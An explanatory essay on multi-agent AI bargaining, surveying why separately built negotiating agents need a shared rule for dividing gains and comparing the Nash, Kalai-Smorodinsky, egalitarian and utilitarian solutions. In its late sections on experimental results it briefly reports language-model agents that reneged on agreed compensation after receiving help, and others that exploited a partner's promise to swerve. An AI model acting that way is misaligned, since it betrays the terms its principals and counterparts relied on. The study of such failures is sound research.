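# Agreeing in advance on a shared bargaining solution among AI developers

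## Why separately built agents need compatible rules for dividing gains

In a bargaining problem, several agreements would benefit all parties, but the parties prefer different ones. For example, if a buyer would pay more than the least the seller would accept, any price in between leaves both better off, but they want opposite ends of the range. AI agents, programs that act for a person or a company with little supervision, now bargain too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's Claude models posted listings, made counteroffers and closed deals for people who then met to swap the goods.

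One company's models ran every agent in that market. In other markets, the two agents negotiating a deal may come from rival developers, and their training may have given them different standards for a fair split. A deal that both owners wanted can then collapse. One remedy is for developers to agree on a single rule for dividing gains before they release their agents. A developer that agrees to build this rule into its agents is called a signatory.

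### The demand game

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 hours on a computing cluster. Each names a share without seeing the other's figure. If the shares add up to 100 hours or less, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 would succeed, but demands of 60 and 50 would leave both agents with nothing, even though they exceed the total by only 10 hours.

The outcomes that use all 100 hours form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Shares of 40 and 40 are not on it, because 20 hours go unused. A party's fallback payoff is what it gets if there is no agreement, which here is zero for both. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no party could do better by changing its own strategy alone, and the demand game has many of them. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, as are 60 and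 40, and even 99 and 1, since an agent facing a demand for 99 can do no better than ask for 1. Two demands for the full 100 are also an equilibrium, although both agents get nothing, because neither can get anything by asking for less. An instruction to play an equilibrium strategy is therefore not enough to determine which number an agent should demand.

Most people would say 50. An even split is a focal point, an option that parties choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. Language models behave in roughly this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the demand game. When different models met, their demands clustered between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Demands in that range seldom add up to more than the total, but they can leave much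 of it unclaimed. If two agents each ask for 40 per cent, for example, a fifth goes to neither. So when nothing distinguishes the parties, developers may have little left to agree on.

Agents that follow different rules can fail to reach a deal when their alternatives differ. Suppose agent A's owner could get 20 hours on another cluster if the talks failed, while agent B's owner could get none. B's developer has taught it to split the total of 100 hours evenly, so it asks for 50. A's developer has taught it to split evenly only what the deal adds. The deal adds 80 hours, since A's owner could have had 20 anyway, so A asks for 20 plus half of 80, or 60. The demands add up to 110 hours, which is more than the total, and the talks fail. A's owner gets 20 hours and B's owner gets none. If both agents had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was, each owner would have received at least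 40.

Each agent followed a bargaining solution rather than acting out of greed. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome based on the possible agreements and what each party would get without one. Such a rule can be stated as an instruction to maximise a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for all parties together.

### Where a fair coin is enough

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues used three small games to show when agents need compatible rules for dividing gains (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, 2021). In each game, two agents, A and B, choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get zero if they choose different concerts. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

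| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric Battle of the Sexes | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric Battle of the Sexes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination, the agents can still choose different concerts, for instance because messages get lost, but any convention will do because neither owner cares which concert they attend.

The symmetric Battle of the Sexes is a bargaining problem because A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky, but the agents can solve it easily by tossing a coin that both can see and following the result. Each then expects a payoff of 2.5, and the total stays at its maximum of 5. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose score stays the same when the parties swap places, supports the coin toss.

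A coin toss does not settle the asymmetric version. Bach yields the larger total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky yields equal payoffs and gives the worse-off party 2 instead of 1. A coin toss gives A an expected 3 and B an expected 1.5, so its total is lower than Bach's and its payoffs are less equal than Stravinsky's. It is best under another respectable rule, which is to maximize the product of the two payoffs. A developer who proposes a coin toss in this game is therefore favoring one rule over the others.

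Impartiality rules out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the outcome that gives it 11, but no impartial welfare function would choose it, because the total is lower, the gap is wider and the worse-off player gets less. A developer whose agent held out for that outcome could hardly defend it as impartial. Disagreements are harder to resolve when each side can justify its preferred outcome with an impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and in their simulations cooperation fell steeply when agents with different welfare functions met.

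Building every agent the same way would not be enough either, because two identical agents can both insist on the option that favours their own side. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, reports this tendency in Battle of the Sexes games between two copies of one model. Pairing different models raised the share of joint choices with the highest total payoff by 6 points in those games, though it lowered that share across all games from 0.63 to 0.57. To be compatible, agents need a rule from which both can work out who gives way.

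### Why negotiating skill does not remove the conflict

Current agents negotiate well, but skill alone may not settle how they divide gains. *PieArena* (2026), which used business-school cases and collected 167 human sessions for comparison, found that the best language agents perform at the level of MBA students. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 13 agents haggled over a price with a simulated counterpart whose private limits only the evaluators knew. The strongest models nearly always closed a deal but differed in how much they won of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also found that agents reached agreement easily across 160 tasks, but many contracts left joint value unused, and many split it unevenly.

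These results suggest that agents don't routinely deadlock over prices. In ordinary haggling, an agent whose offer is refused can lower its demand and try again. But the results measure skill at closing deals and winning a larger share, and being equally good at holding out doesn't help two agents agree on which share is right. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, the model an agent ran on affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. When skill decides the split, a developer with a weaker model has more reason to want a rule than a developer with a stronger one.

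Agents that are disposed to cooperate still need compatible rules for dividing gains. Affonso also ran the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if neither defects. Rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for one model to 71.5 per cent for another, yet the cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining. This makes sense because the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, while a bargaining problem has several, and agents that are willing to cooperate may still disagree about which to choose.

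In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that no amount of intelligence would remove the difficulty. He suggests that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to avert the Cuban missile crisis. In his simplest model, one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a territory, and war follows if the other party refuses.

An agent might refuse an unfair offer, even knowing that war will follow, because it has a standing commitment to reject such offers. This commitment protects the agent, since one known to accept anything will receive very poor offers. Torges adds that training could instil such a commitment without any developer intending it, through competition among agents in an evolution-like environment or through imitation of people, who often reject unfair offers themselves.

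The model is crude, and Torges considers the objection that real parties could fight a little and then resume negotiating. He replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how the commitments might go wrong. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource before either has had time to verify what the other has done, and so discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Neither has made a simple blunder, since the same move would have worked against a slower opponent. Each AI could instead promise to back down if it discovered a clash, but that would give its opponent a reason to demand a lot.

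Torges argues that agents who disagree about which rule is fair may also disagree about the procedure for choosing one, because any procedure will favour somebody. Choosing the procedure is then a new bargaining problem, and so on, which he describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down". This regress does not prove that agents will fail to agree, and Torges allows that sufficiently reasonable agents might discuss the principles behind rival rules and settle on one that both can accept. He doubts only that training will reliably produce such agents. The negotiation tests above cannot show whether agents with opposed principles can reason their way to a common one, because they measure only the terms that agents reach. Torges would rather have developers act first, while they still know too little about the consequences to tell whom a given rule will favour.

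### From a standards meeting to a game between developers

The idea of settling such rules in advance is older than language models. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a lecture Jeffrey Rosenschein gave in 1993, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony sitting down to write the rules by which their handheld digital assistants will schedule meetings with one another. One designer wants a protocol that reaches agreement fast, even if the agreements are not the best possible. The IBM designer cares most that no agent can manipulate another. Another designer wants the highest average benefit across all agents.

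Rosenschein and Zlotkin did not mean to choose for them. They offered five attributes by which the committee could compare protocols:

- efficiency: no other agreement would help one agent without hurting another;
- stability: no agent gains by departing from its strategy;
- simplicity: negotiation takes little computing and little communication;
- distribution: the system needs no central decision-maker;
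- symmetry: no agent has a special role.

Their telephone example shows why the public rules matter even when every agent is selfish. A telephone collects bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute from three long-distance carriers and picks the lowest. If the winner receives its own bid, the 18-cent carrier has a reason to guess at its rivals' limits and bid 21. It may then lose a call that it could have carried most cheaply, and all the carriers will spend money studying one another. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, 20 cents, a carrier gains nothing by inflating its price, and the honest bid becomes the best one to program. The caller then pays 2 cents a minute more than the winning bid.

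The five attributes do not determine how to divide the gains, though. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, both concerts are efficient and stable. A simple, distributed protocol that gives neither agent a special role could lead to either, so the committee would still have to decide whether A gets 4 or 2.

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models the committee's position as a game. The players are the principals, the parties for whom the agents act, which in this case are the developers. Each principal chooses which agent to deploy. All principals choose at the same time, the agents act on their behalf from then on, and each principal's payoff depends on all the agents together. Clifton assumes that each agent has exactly the same goals as its principal, so any failure in the model is due to poor coordination rather than misalignment.

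Ideally, in this model, the outcome would be the best one according to an agreed welfare function, which would combine total benefit, fairness and whatever else the principals care about. All the principals could accept such an outcome. The agents would also be in equilibrium, so that no principal could gain by swapping its agent for one of a different design. This would make the principals' agreement self-enforcing, because a principal that expects the others to keep to it does best by keeping to it too.

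Agreeing on a welfare function does not achieve this by itself, because of what Clifton calls the equilibrium selection problem. When agents interact repeatedly, game theorists' "folk theorems" show that almost any pattern of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure alone, since the players can threaten to punish departures. Clifton's example is a repeated, asymmetric game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield and both suffer if neither does. Taking turns would give the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Equal payoffs would require twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. The player that can do more damage might claim a larger share for that reason. An agent that plays one of these patterns flawlessly can do arbitrarily badly against an agent that flawlessly plays another.

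Agents can fail to coordinate even when their developers share a welfare function. Suppose both developers favour taking turns in the symmetric Battle of the Sexes, but one's agent begins with Bach and the other's begins with Stravinsky. Both agents then alternate, so they never attend the same concert.

### What a complete agreement specifies

A shared rule therefore has to say a good deal more than "be fair". Stastny and colleagues define a norm as having three parts: the behaviour that complies with it, a test for deviations, and the punishment that follows one. To derive the complying behaviour from a bargaining solution, agents also need common inputs. A complete agreement covers at least these items:

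1. What the agents are dividing. Two agents that both believe in even splits will clash if one has in mind today's delivery and the other the whole year's contract.
2. How to measure utility, the number that stands for how much a party values an outcome. If B reported its payoffs on a scale three times as large, the asymmetric game would read (4, 3) for Bach and (2, 6) for Stravinsky. The higher total would move from Bach to Stravinsky, although nothing about the concerts had changed.
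3. The fallback payoffs. In the cluster example, A's 20 hours elsewhere turned an even split into 60 and 40. B has to accept that figure of 20 before it can accept the result.
4. The rule, which selects an outcome from these inputs.
5. How to break ties. In the asymmetric game, the rule that multiplies payoffs scores Bach at 4 × 1 and Stravinsky at 2 × 2, so two agents with the same rule could go to different concerts. A coin toss scores higher, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, but then the developers have to provide a coin that both agents trust and say which face means Bach.
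6. What counts as a deviation. An agent that turns up at the wrong concert may be cheating, may have miscalculated, or may be applying another defensible rule. In one of the environments that Stastny and colleagues built, agents mistook a partner's pursuit of a different impartial rule for cheating and punished it.
7. The response to a deviation. Suppose the agents play the asymmetric game repeatedly under a norm of always choosing Bach, and A answers any departure by simply continuing to choose Bach. B then gets 0 instead of 1 in every round in which it strays, so straying does not pay. It also costs A 4 each time. A mirror-image norm of always choosing Stravinsky would hold up equally well, which is why the developers have to name one.

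Agents that share a rule for dividing gains can still fail to reach a deal if they apply it to different estimates. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that have different evidence about what the goods are worth to the buyer. Suppose the goods cost the seller 40 and both agents have orders to insist on half the surplus. The seller's agent estimates the buyer's value at 100, so it will not accept less than 70. The buyer's agent estimates it at 60, so it will not pay more than 50. They make no sale, although one would benefit both sides on either estimate. An agreement on the rule alone would not have helped, because each agent would still have used its own estimate.

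### A shared rule or a single agent

Developers who had settled every item on that list would still have separate agents. Each agent would work for its own principal, keep its own private information and apply the shared rule afresh in each encounter. Torges treats a joint system as a separate option, which could range from a common engineering project to a full merger. If all developers took part, they would bargain with each other, instead of their AI systems doing so, over how the joint system should trade off their goals or how to divide the equity. Rosenschein and Zlotkin made a similar distinction in 1993. A single designer can impose good behaviour on every part of a system, but when the designers are separate, the most anyone can do is arrange the environment so that self-interested agents do well by behaving as hoped.

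On the merits, Torges leans towards the joint system because it removes the bargaining and partners would find it harder to back out. But he expects developers to prefer a shared standard. Organisations that merge their work need common management, and the effort of arranging this grows quickly as more developers join, while adding a signatory to a standard takes little extra effort. He knows of no case in which actors merged, or built one system in place of several, to solve a coordination problem; they write standards instead. Rival national projects would be especially reluctant to merge.

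Clifton also describes an arrangement that requires less than full coordination on agent design. Developers would keep their own designs and training methods and agree only on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters, such as those that might escalate into destructive conflict. The agreement would not cover everyday haggling over prices, which current agents already manage without a common rule.

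## What happens when agents trained on different rules meet

In theory, two agents that each follow a defensible rule can end up with nothing. To see whether learning agents fail in the same way, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. They compared self-play, in which an agent meets the partner it trained with, with cross-play, in which it meets a partner trained separately. Developers who release agents independently put them into cross-play, even if they have tested them only in self-play.

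### Four games and two ways of learning

Two of the four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair therefore does best if each player takes only coins of its own colour.

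The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. The other is a modified Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. The players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to take it, and only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but leaves one player better off than the other. A rule that also takes inequality into account would let the player who gains less sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

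Each agent learned by one of two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), when an agent adjusts its strategy, it takes into account how the adjustment will change what its partner learns next. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, unlike in LOLA, the developer chooses a welfare function. The algorithm then trains a cooperative strategy that maximises this function and a punishing strategy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares the partner's move with the cooperative one and switches to punishment for a while if it detects a defection.

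Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent one of two welfare functions. The total rule adds up the two players' rewards. The equality rule subtracts from that sum a penalty for any gap between the players' running rewards, which give less weight to older rewards.

Scoring the results was awkward, because judging every pair by its total would have favoured the total rule. For each welfare function *w* in the test, they therefore measured how far a pair had got from complete failure towards the best possible result, and they kept the higher figure:

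score = max over *w* of [*w*(result) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(failure)]

In the concert game, failure means a payoff of zero for both players. A pair that always chooses Stravinsky gets 4 out of 5 on the total rule, or 0.8, and 1 on the equality rule, so its score is 1, the higher of the two. A pair that always chooses Bach also scores 1. A low score therefore means the outcome was poor by both standards.

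### How far cooperation fell

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with unfamiliar partners as well as with their own. In the two bargaining games, scores fell mildly when separately trained agents shared a rule and steeply when their rules differed.

The LOLA agents also failed, even though they had not been assigned bargaining rules. In the concert game, separate training runs of the same algorithm settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then clashed. A developer that never thinks about bargaining rules may therefore still release an agent that in effect follows one.

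Some of the evidence is cleaner than real deployments would be. In the concert game, agents trained on the total rule sometimes learned to produce the equal outcome instead. The researchers discarded these agents, so the steep fall in that game was measured only in agents that had learned their assigned rules properly. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA nearly always learned something close to the equal outcome. The researchers labelled the runs closest to the total rule's outcome "utilitarian", but they differed little from the other runs, and pairing the two kinds caused little extra failure.

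### How an agent mistakes fairness for cheating

In the concert game, tit-for-tat agents with different rules kept choosing different concerts. They did not treat each other's choices as defections, but they had no other cooperative strategy to try.

In the modified Coin Game, agents trained on different rules did worse than that, because they punished each other's attempts at fairness. Suppose red gains more from the Cooperation coins and follows the total rule, while blue follows the equality rule. Blue takes a Disagreement coin to even things up. This lowers the total, so under red's rule it looks just like selfish play, and red starts to punish blue. Red can do this by waiting, which stops both players from collecting anything. Blue then loses its compensation and its share of the Cooperation coins, even though it followed an impartial rule throughout.

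The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents in this game, including agents that accept either rule.

| First agent accepts | Partner accepts total rule only | Partner accepts equality rule only | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rule only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality rule only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents trained on the two different rules scored 0.12 in one pair of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because the roles are unequal. If the player who gains less follows the total rule, it never asks for compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish. A difference in rules therefore does harm only where the rules call for incompatible moves, and a test that tried the agents in only one arrangement could miss the problem.

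### Agents that accept more than one rule

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent, which holds a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the partner's behaviour departs from that function, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different one. If so, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only if the behaviour looks like a real defection.

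If both agents in the concert game accept either rule and draw one at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching on each draw, so they need two draws on average. If only one of them is flexible, it draws until it picks its partner's rule. Cooperation in this game failed only when the agents had no accepted rule in common. In the modified Coin Game, the score for clashing rules rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the partner also accepted the total rule, and to 0.91 when the first agent also accepted the equality rule.

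This depends on some generous assumptions. The researchers wrote the list of welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them by hand, and every agent knew its partner's rewards exactly. An agent without that knowledge would find it much harder to tell an unfamiliar fairness rule from greed, because the same demand can be modest or greedy depending on what the other side stands to gain. Switching between welfare functions also doesn't help two agents that hold different beliefs about the world.

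### What flexibility costs

When a flexible agent meets an inflexible one, they end up using the inflexible agent's preferred rule. In the concert game, suppose A prefers the rule that selects Bach and B prefers the rule that selects Stravinsky. Suppose also that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. Excluding the rounds spent finding a match, the average payoffs per round are as follows, with A's first.

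| | B accepts only its own rule | B accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts only its own rule | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A accepts either rule | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A does better by being rigid if B is flexible (4 instead of 3) and by being flexible if B is rigid (2 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. This is a game of Chicken, so developers who choose their agents' sets of acceptable rules separately replace the old bargaining problem with a new one. Each has a reason to accept more than one rule but would prefer that the other do so instead.

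Stastny and colleagues also show that better engineering cannot remove this loss. Suppose always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky are both equilibria, and each agent plays its part in the one it prefers. A can then average no more than 2, which is what it would get under B's rule. If A's Bach strategy earned more than 2 against B's Stravinsky strategy, A would gain by switching to it when both play Stravinsky, so always choosing Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can average no more than 1. An agent that does better than this against partners with other rules must have given up its equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

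The agents may also fall well short of that limit. If each permanently punishes a departure, A will then always go to Bach and B to Stravinsky, and both will get nothing.

### Whether language models follow different rules

These were small networks trained from scratch on one game at a time. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so they might share a standard of fairness that the small networks lacked. But the evidence so far suggests that language models' bargaining habits differ, and that testing one model at a time can hide the differences.

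In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. Some groups were made up of people (216 in all), some of copies of either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of Bayesian agents, programs that estimated from past offers how much the other players valued their chips. With three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62 per cent of the possible gains and human groups 59 per cent.

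The three kinds of player traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they still made the largest gains, 74 to 80 per cent across the versions of the game. The experiment shows that groups with different norms can get similar results, but no group mixed the three kinds, so it doesn't show what happens when they meet. The two language models are also old.

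Affonso covers more models. In the demand game, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the total, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. He reports average demands but not how often each pair's demands were compatible. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once each per game.

In his cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected, and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3 per cent. If such models also mistook an unfamiliar fairness rule for defection, they would seldom cooperate afterwards. Cooperation rates also change between versions. They fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A developer that tuned its agent to a rival's current model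 could find it poorly matched to the next version.

### What happens when different models meet

When models can haggle, differences in their habits mostly affect who gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Although all the models had the same kind of prompt, they behaved as if they had different ideas of a normal price.

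Negotiations between flagship models from different developers still ended in deals. Google's Gemini took 67 per cent of the gains as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Qwen took only 27 per cent as a seller. When two developers' models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the split moved by 7 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, whereas Qwen's flagship, when selling, tended to make passive counter-offers of cost plus a margin. An agent that starts from its costs will concede to one that starts from the deal's total value, much as a flexible agent concedes to a rigid one.

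Across the study, agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When payoffs shrank with each round, this delay lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains.

Pairing different models can even improve the outcome. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents drew on a common pool of resources for private projects. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders simultaneously. As in the demand game, both got nothing if their orders exceeded the supply. In the scenarios with the most conflict, the best joint reward was half of what the two could have earned if each had had the pool to itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the best joint reward in these scenarios, compared with 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini and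 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet 4.5.

In the high-conflict scenarios, agents that could exchange messages achieved an average of 63 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for copies of the same model that could not. But agents often settled for equal splits when an unequal plan would have earned more in total, so a default that prevents clashes can also waste resources. The scenarios also gave both sides equal prospects, because each could earn the same alone and the best joint plan could favour either. This removes the asymmetry that made the rules diverge in the work of Stastny and colleagues.

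*GT-HarmBench* has the same limitation. It reports lower scores for mixed pairs, but the models in those pairs never interacted. Each model answered every scenario in both roles without learning anything about its partner, so the researchers could combine any two models' answers afterwards. This is a fair way to score a single simultaneous choice, but it gives agents no chance to adapt, argue or punish.

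The loss fell mainly on cooperative models. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 0.88 with a copy of itself to 0.67 with other models, mostly because its partners defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Mixed pairs did 13 points worse in that game on average. They did better on average in Battle of the Sexes, but GPT-5.2 gained 22 points while the two Claude models lost 9 or 10. All the games were symmetric, and in every game except Chicken the same outcomes were best by total payoff, by the worse-off player's payoff and by the product of gains. The drop from 0.63 to 0.57 is therefore weak evidence about disagreement over fairness.

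Weak models can cause similar failures for a different reason. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, large models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with each other, but when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected, they ended up defecting too. The small model also had trouble randomising, and turn-taking in Battle of the Sexes broke down when it played, problems that an agreement on fairness would not fix.

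### Whether agreeing on a rule would be enough

The most direct evidence comes from the small networks. In the modified Coin Game, separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both followed the total rule and 0.95 when both followed the equality rule, compared with 0.12 in the damaging clash. Sharing a rule restored most of the cooperation in this game, but the agents also had the same correct model of the game and of each other's rewards.

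None of the language-model experiments makes this comparison. It would require models from different developers to bargain over an asymmetric problem, first with conflicting rules and then with a common one, and to work out for themselves what the rule implied.

The nearest substitute for a direct test is an experiment in *GT-HarmBench* in which a trusted mediator privately recommended an action to each player. The mediator chose the actions that maximised the product of the players' gains, with each player's gain measured from that player's lowest payoff in the game. Across six models, the share of joint choices with the highest total payoff rose by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Models will evidently act on a common standard when they are told which action it recommends, but agents that shared only the formula would have to work out that action from their own information.

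Telling a model what its partner would do could backfire. When the researchers told models in the Chicken scenarios that the other party had promised to swerve, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent, because each model took the other's promise as a chance to drive straight on. When the promise was a binding contract, crashes rose to 38 per cent.

An agent may also accept terms and then ignore them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) paired GPT-4.1 with two other models in a board game in which players depended on each other's resources. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to compensate GPT-4.1 for its moves, while Qwen-3-30B kept 6 per cent. When Qwen moved first, it used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating. Contracts that enforced the transfers prevented this and kept the joint reward high, although the stronger model gave up some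 of its own reward to help the weaker one.

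## Choosing among the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules

Stastny and colleagues list four rules that developers could build into their agents. The Nash rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The egalitarian rule gives all parties equal gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises the total gain.

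For two parties, let *x* and *y* be the payoffs of A and B, let *d*A and *d*B be their fallback payoffs, and let *m*A and *m*B be the most each could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than its fallback. The rules are then:

- Nash: maximise (*x* − *d*A) × (*y* − *d*B).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: take the highest point at which (*x* − *d*A) / (*m*A − *d*A) = (*y* − *d*B) / (*m*B − *d*B).
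- Egalitarian: take the highest point at which *x* − *d*A = *y* − *d*B.
- Utilitarian: maximise *x* + *y*, among deals that leave neither party below its fallback.

### One problem, four answers

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, are negotiating over a joint project that could follow one of three plans. Plan 1 is worth 0 to A's owner and 6 to B's, Plan 2 is worth 4 and 5, and Plan 3 is worth 10 and 0. The agents may also choose a plan by lottery or leave some of the gains unused, and both owners get 0 if the talks fail. If *x* is the average payoff to A's owner and *y* the average payoff to B's, the possible payoffs fill the area with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 5) and (10, 0). The Pareto frontier follows the line *y* = 6 − *x*/4 from Plan 1 to Plan 2 and the line *y* = 5(10 − *x*)/6 from Plan 2 to Plan 3.

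The utilitarian rule needs only the corners. The totals are 6, 9 and 10, so it selects Plan 3.

The Nash rule maximizes the product *xy*, which rises all along the first edge and reaches 20 at Plan 2. On the second edge the product equals 5*x*(10 − *x*)/6, which is largest at *x* = 5, halfway between 0 and 10. B then gets 25/6, or about 4.17, and the product is about 20.8.

A's best payoff is 10 and B's is 6, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives B 0.6 for every 1 that A gets. Setting 0.6*x* = 5(10 − *x*)/6 gives *x* = 5.81 and *y* = 3.49, which is 58 per cent of each party's best payoff. Under the egalitarian rule, both get the same payoff, so *x* = 5(10 − *x*)/6 and each gets 50/11, or 4.55.

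| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.81 | 3.49 | 9.30 |
| Nash | 5 | 4.17 | 9.17 |
| Egalitarian | 4.55 | 4.55 | 9.09 |

If A claims its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 5.81 and B claims its Nash share of 4.17, no deal can satisfy both, because a deal that gives A 5.81 leaves at most 3.49 for B. In a demand game both get nothing, although the two rules differ by less than one unit for either party. If they swap rules, A asks for 5 and B for 3.49. These demands are compatible, but B could have had 0.68 more without reducing A's payoff. A's payoff falls and B's rises from the top of the table to the bottom, so their demands are incompatible whenever A's rule is higher in the table than B's.

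The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules never choose outcomes very far apart. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) rescales payoffs so that each party's best is 1, then calculates the largest possible distance between two rules' choices. That maximum is 0.37 for Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, whose choices are 0.14 apart in the project example. A utilitarian rule applied to the rescaled payoffs can choose an outcome 0.71 away from either.

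### What each rule preserves

Economists compare bargaining solutions by their axioms, the properties a rule has in every bargaining problem. Pareto optimality means that the rule selects a deal on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry means that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Neither axiom is very controversial, but the egalitarian rule must be modified to satisfy Pareto optimality. Suppose the project could give A any payoff up to 10 and B any payoff up to 6, with neither payoff affecting the other. The plain egalitarian rule would choose (6, 6), even though A could get 4 more without reducing B's payoff.

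The other axioms separate the rules, as some changes to the project example show.

*Independence of utility scale.* Suppose B's developer records the same preferences in units half the size, so that all of B's payoffs double. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the same deals. The utilitarian rule now selects Plan 2 instead of Plan 3, because the plans' totals become 12, 14 and 10, and this change helps B. The egalitarian rule now selects a deal worth 6.25 to each on the new scale, which leaves B worse off because its 6.25 is only 3.13 on the old scale.

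*Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Suppose a regulator forbids any deal worth more than 7 to A. The deals chosen by the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules are all still allowed. The Nash and egalitarian rules still choose the same deals, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from (5.81, 3.49) to (4.93, 4.23) because A's best possible payoff has fallen. B therefore gains from a ban on deals that the rule would not have chosen anyway.

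*Monotonicity.* Suppose a new plan becomes available that is worth 10 to A and 3.5 to B. The first edge of the frontier now extends in a straight line to that point, and everything that was possible before still is. The Nash rule selects the new plan, so A's payoff doubles while B's falls from 4.17 to 3.5. Both gain under the other two rules, with payoffs of (7.06, 4.24) under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 4.8 each under the egalitarian rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed their rule as an alternative to Nash's in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (2014) retells their example against Nash's rule, which has the same pattern. The possibilities grow, and the Nash payoffs move from (75, 75) to (100, 70).

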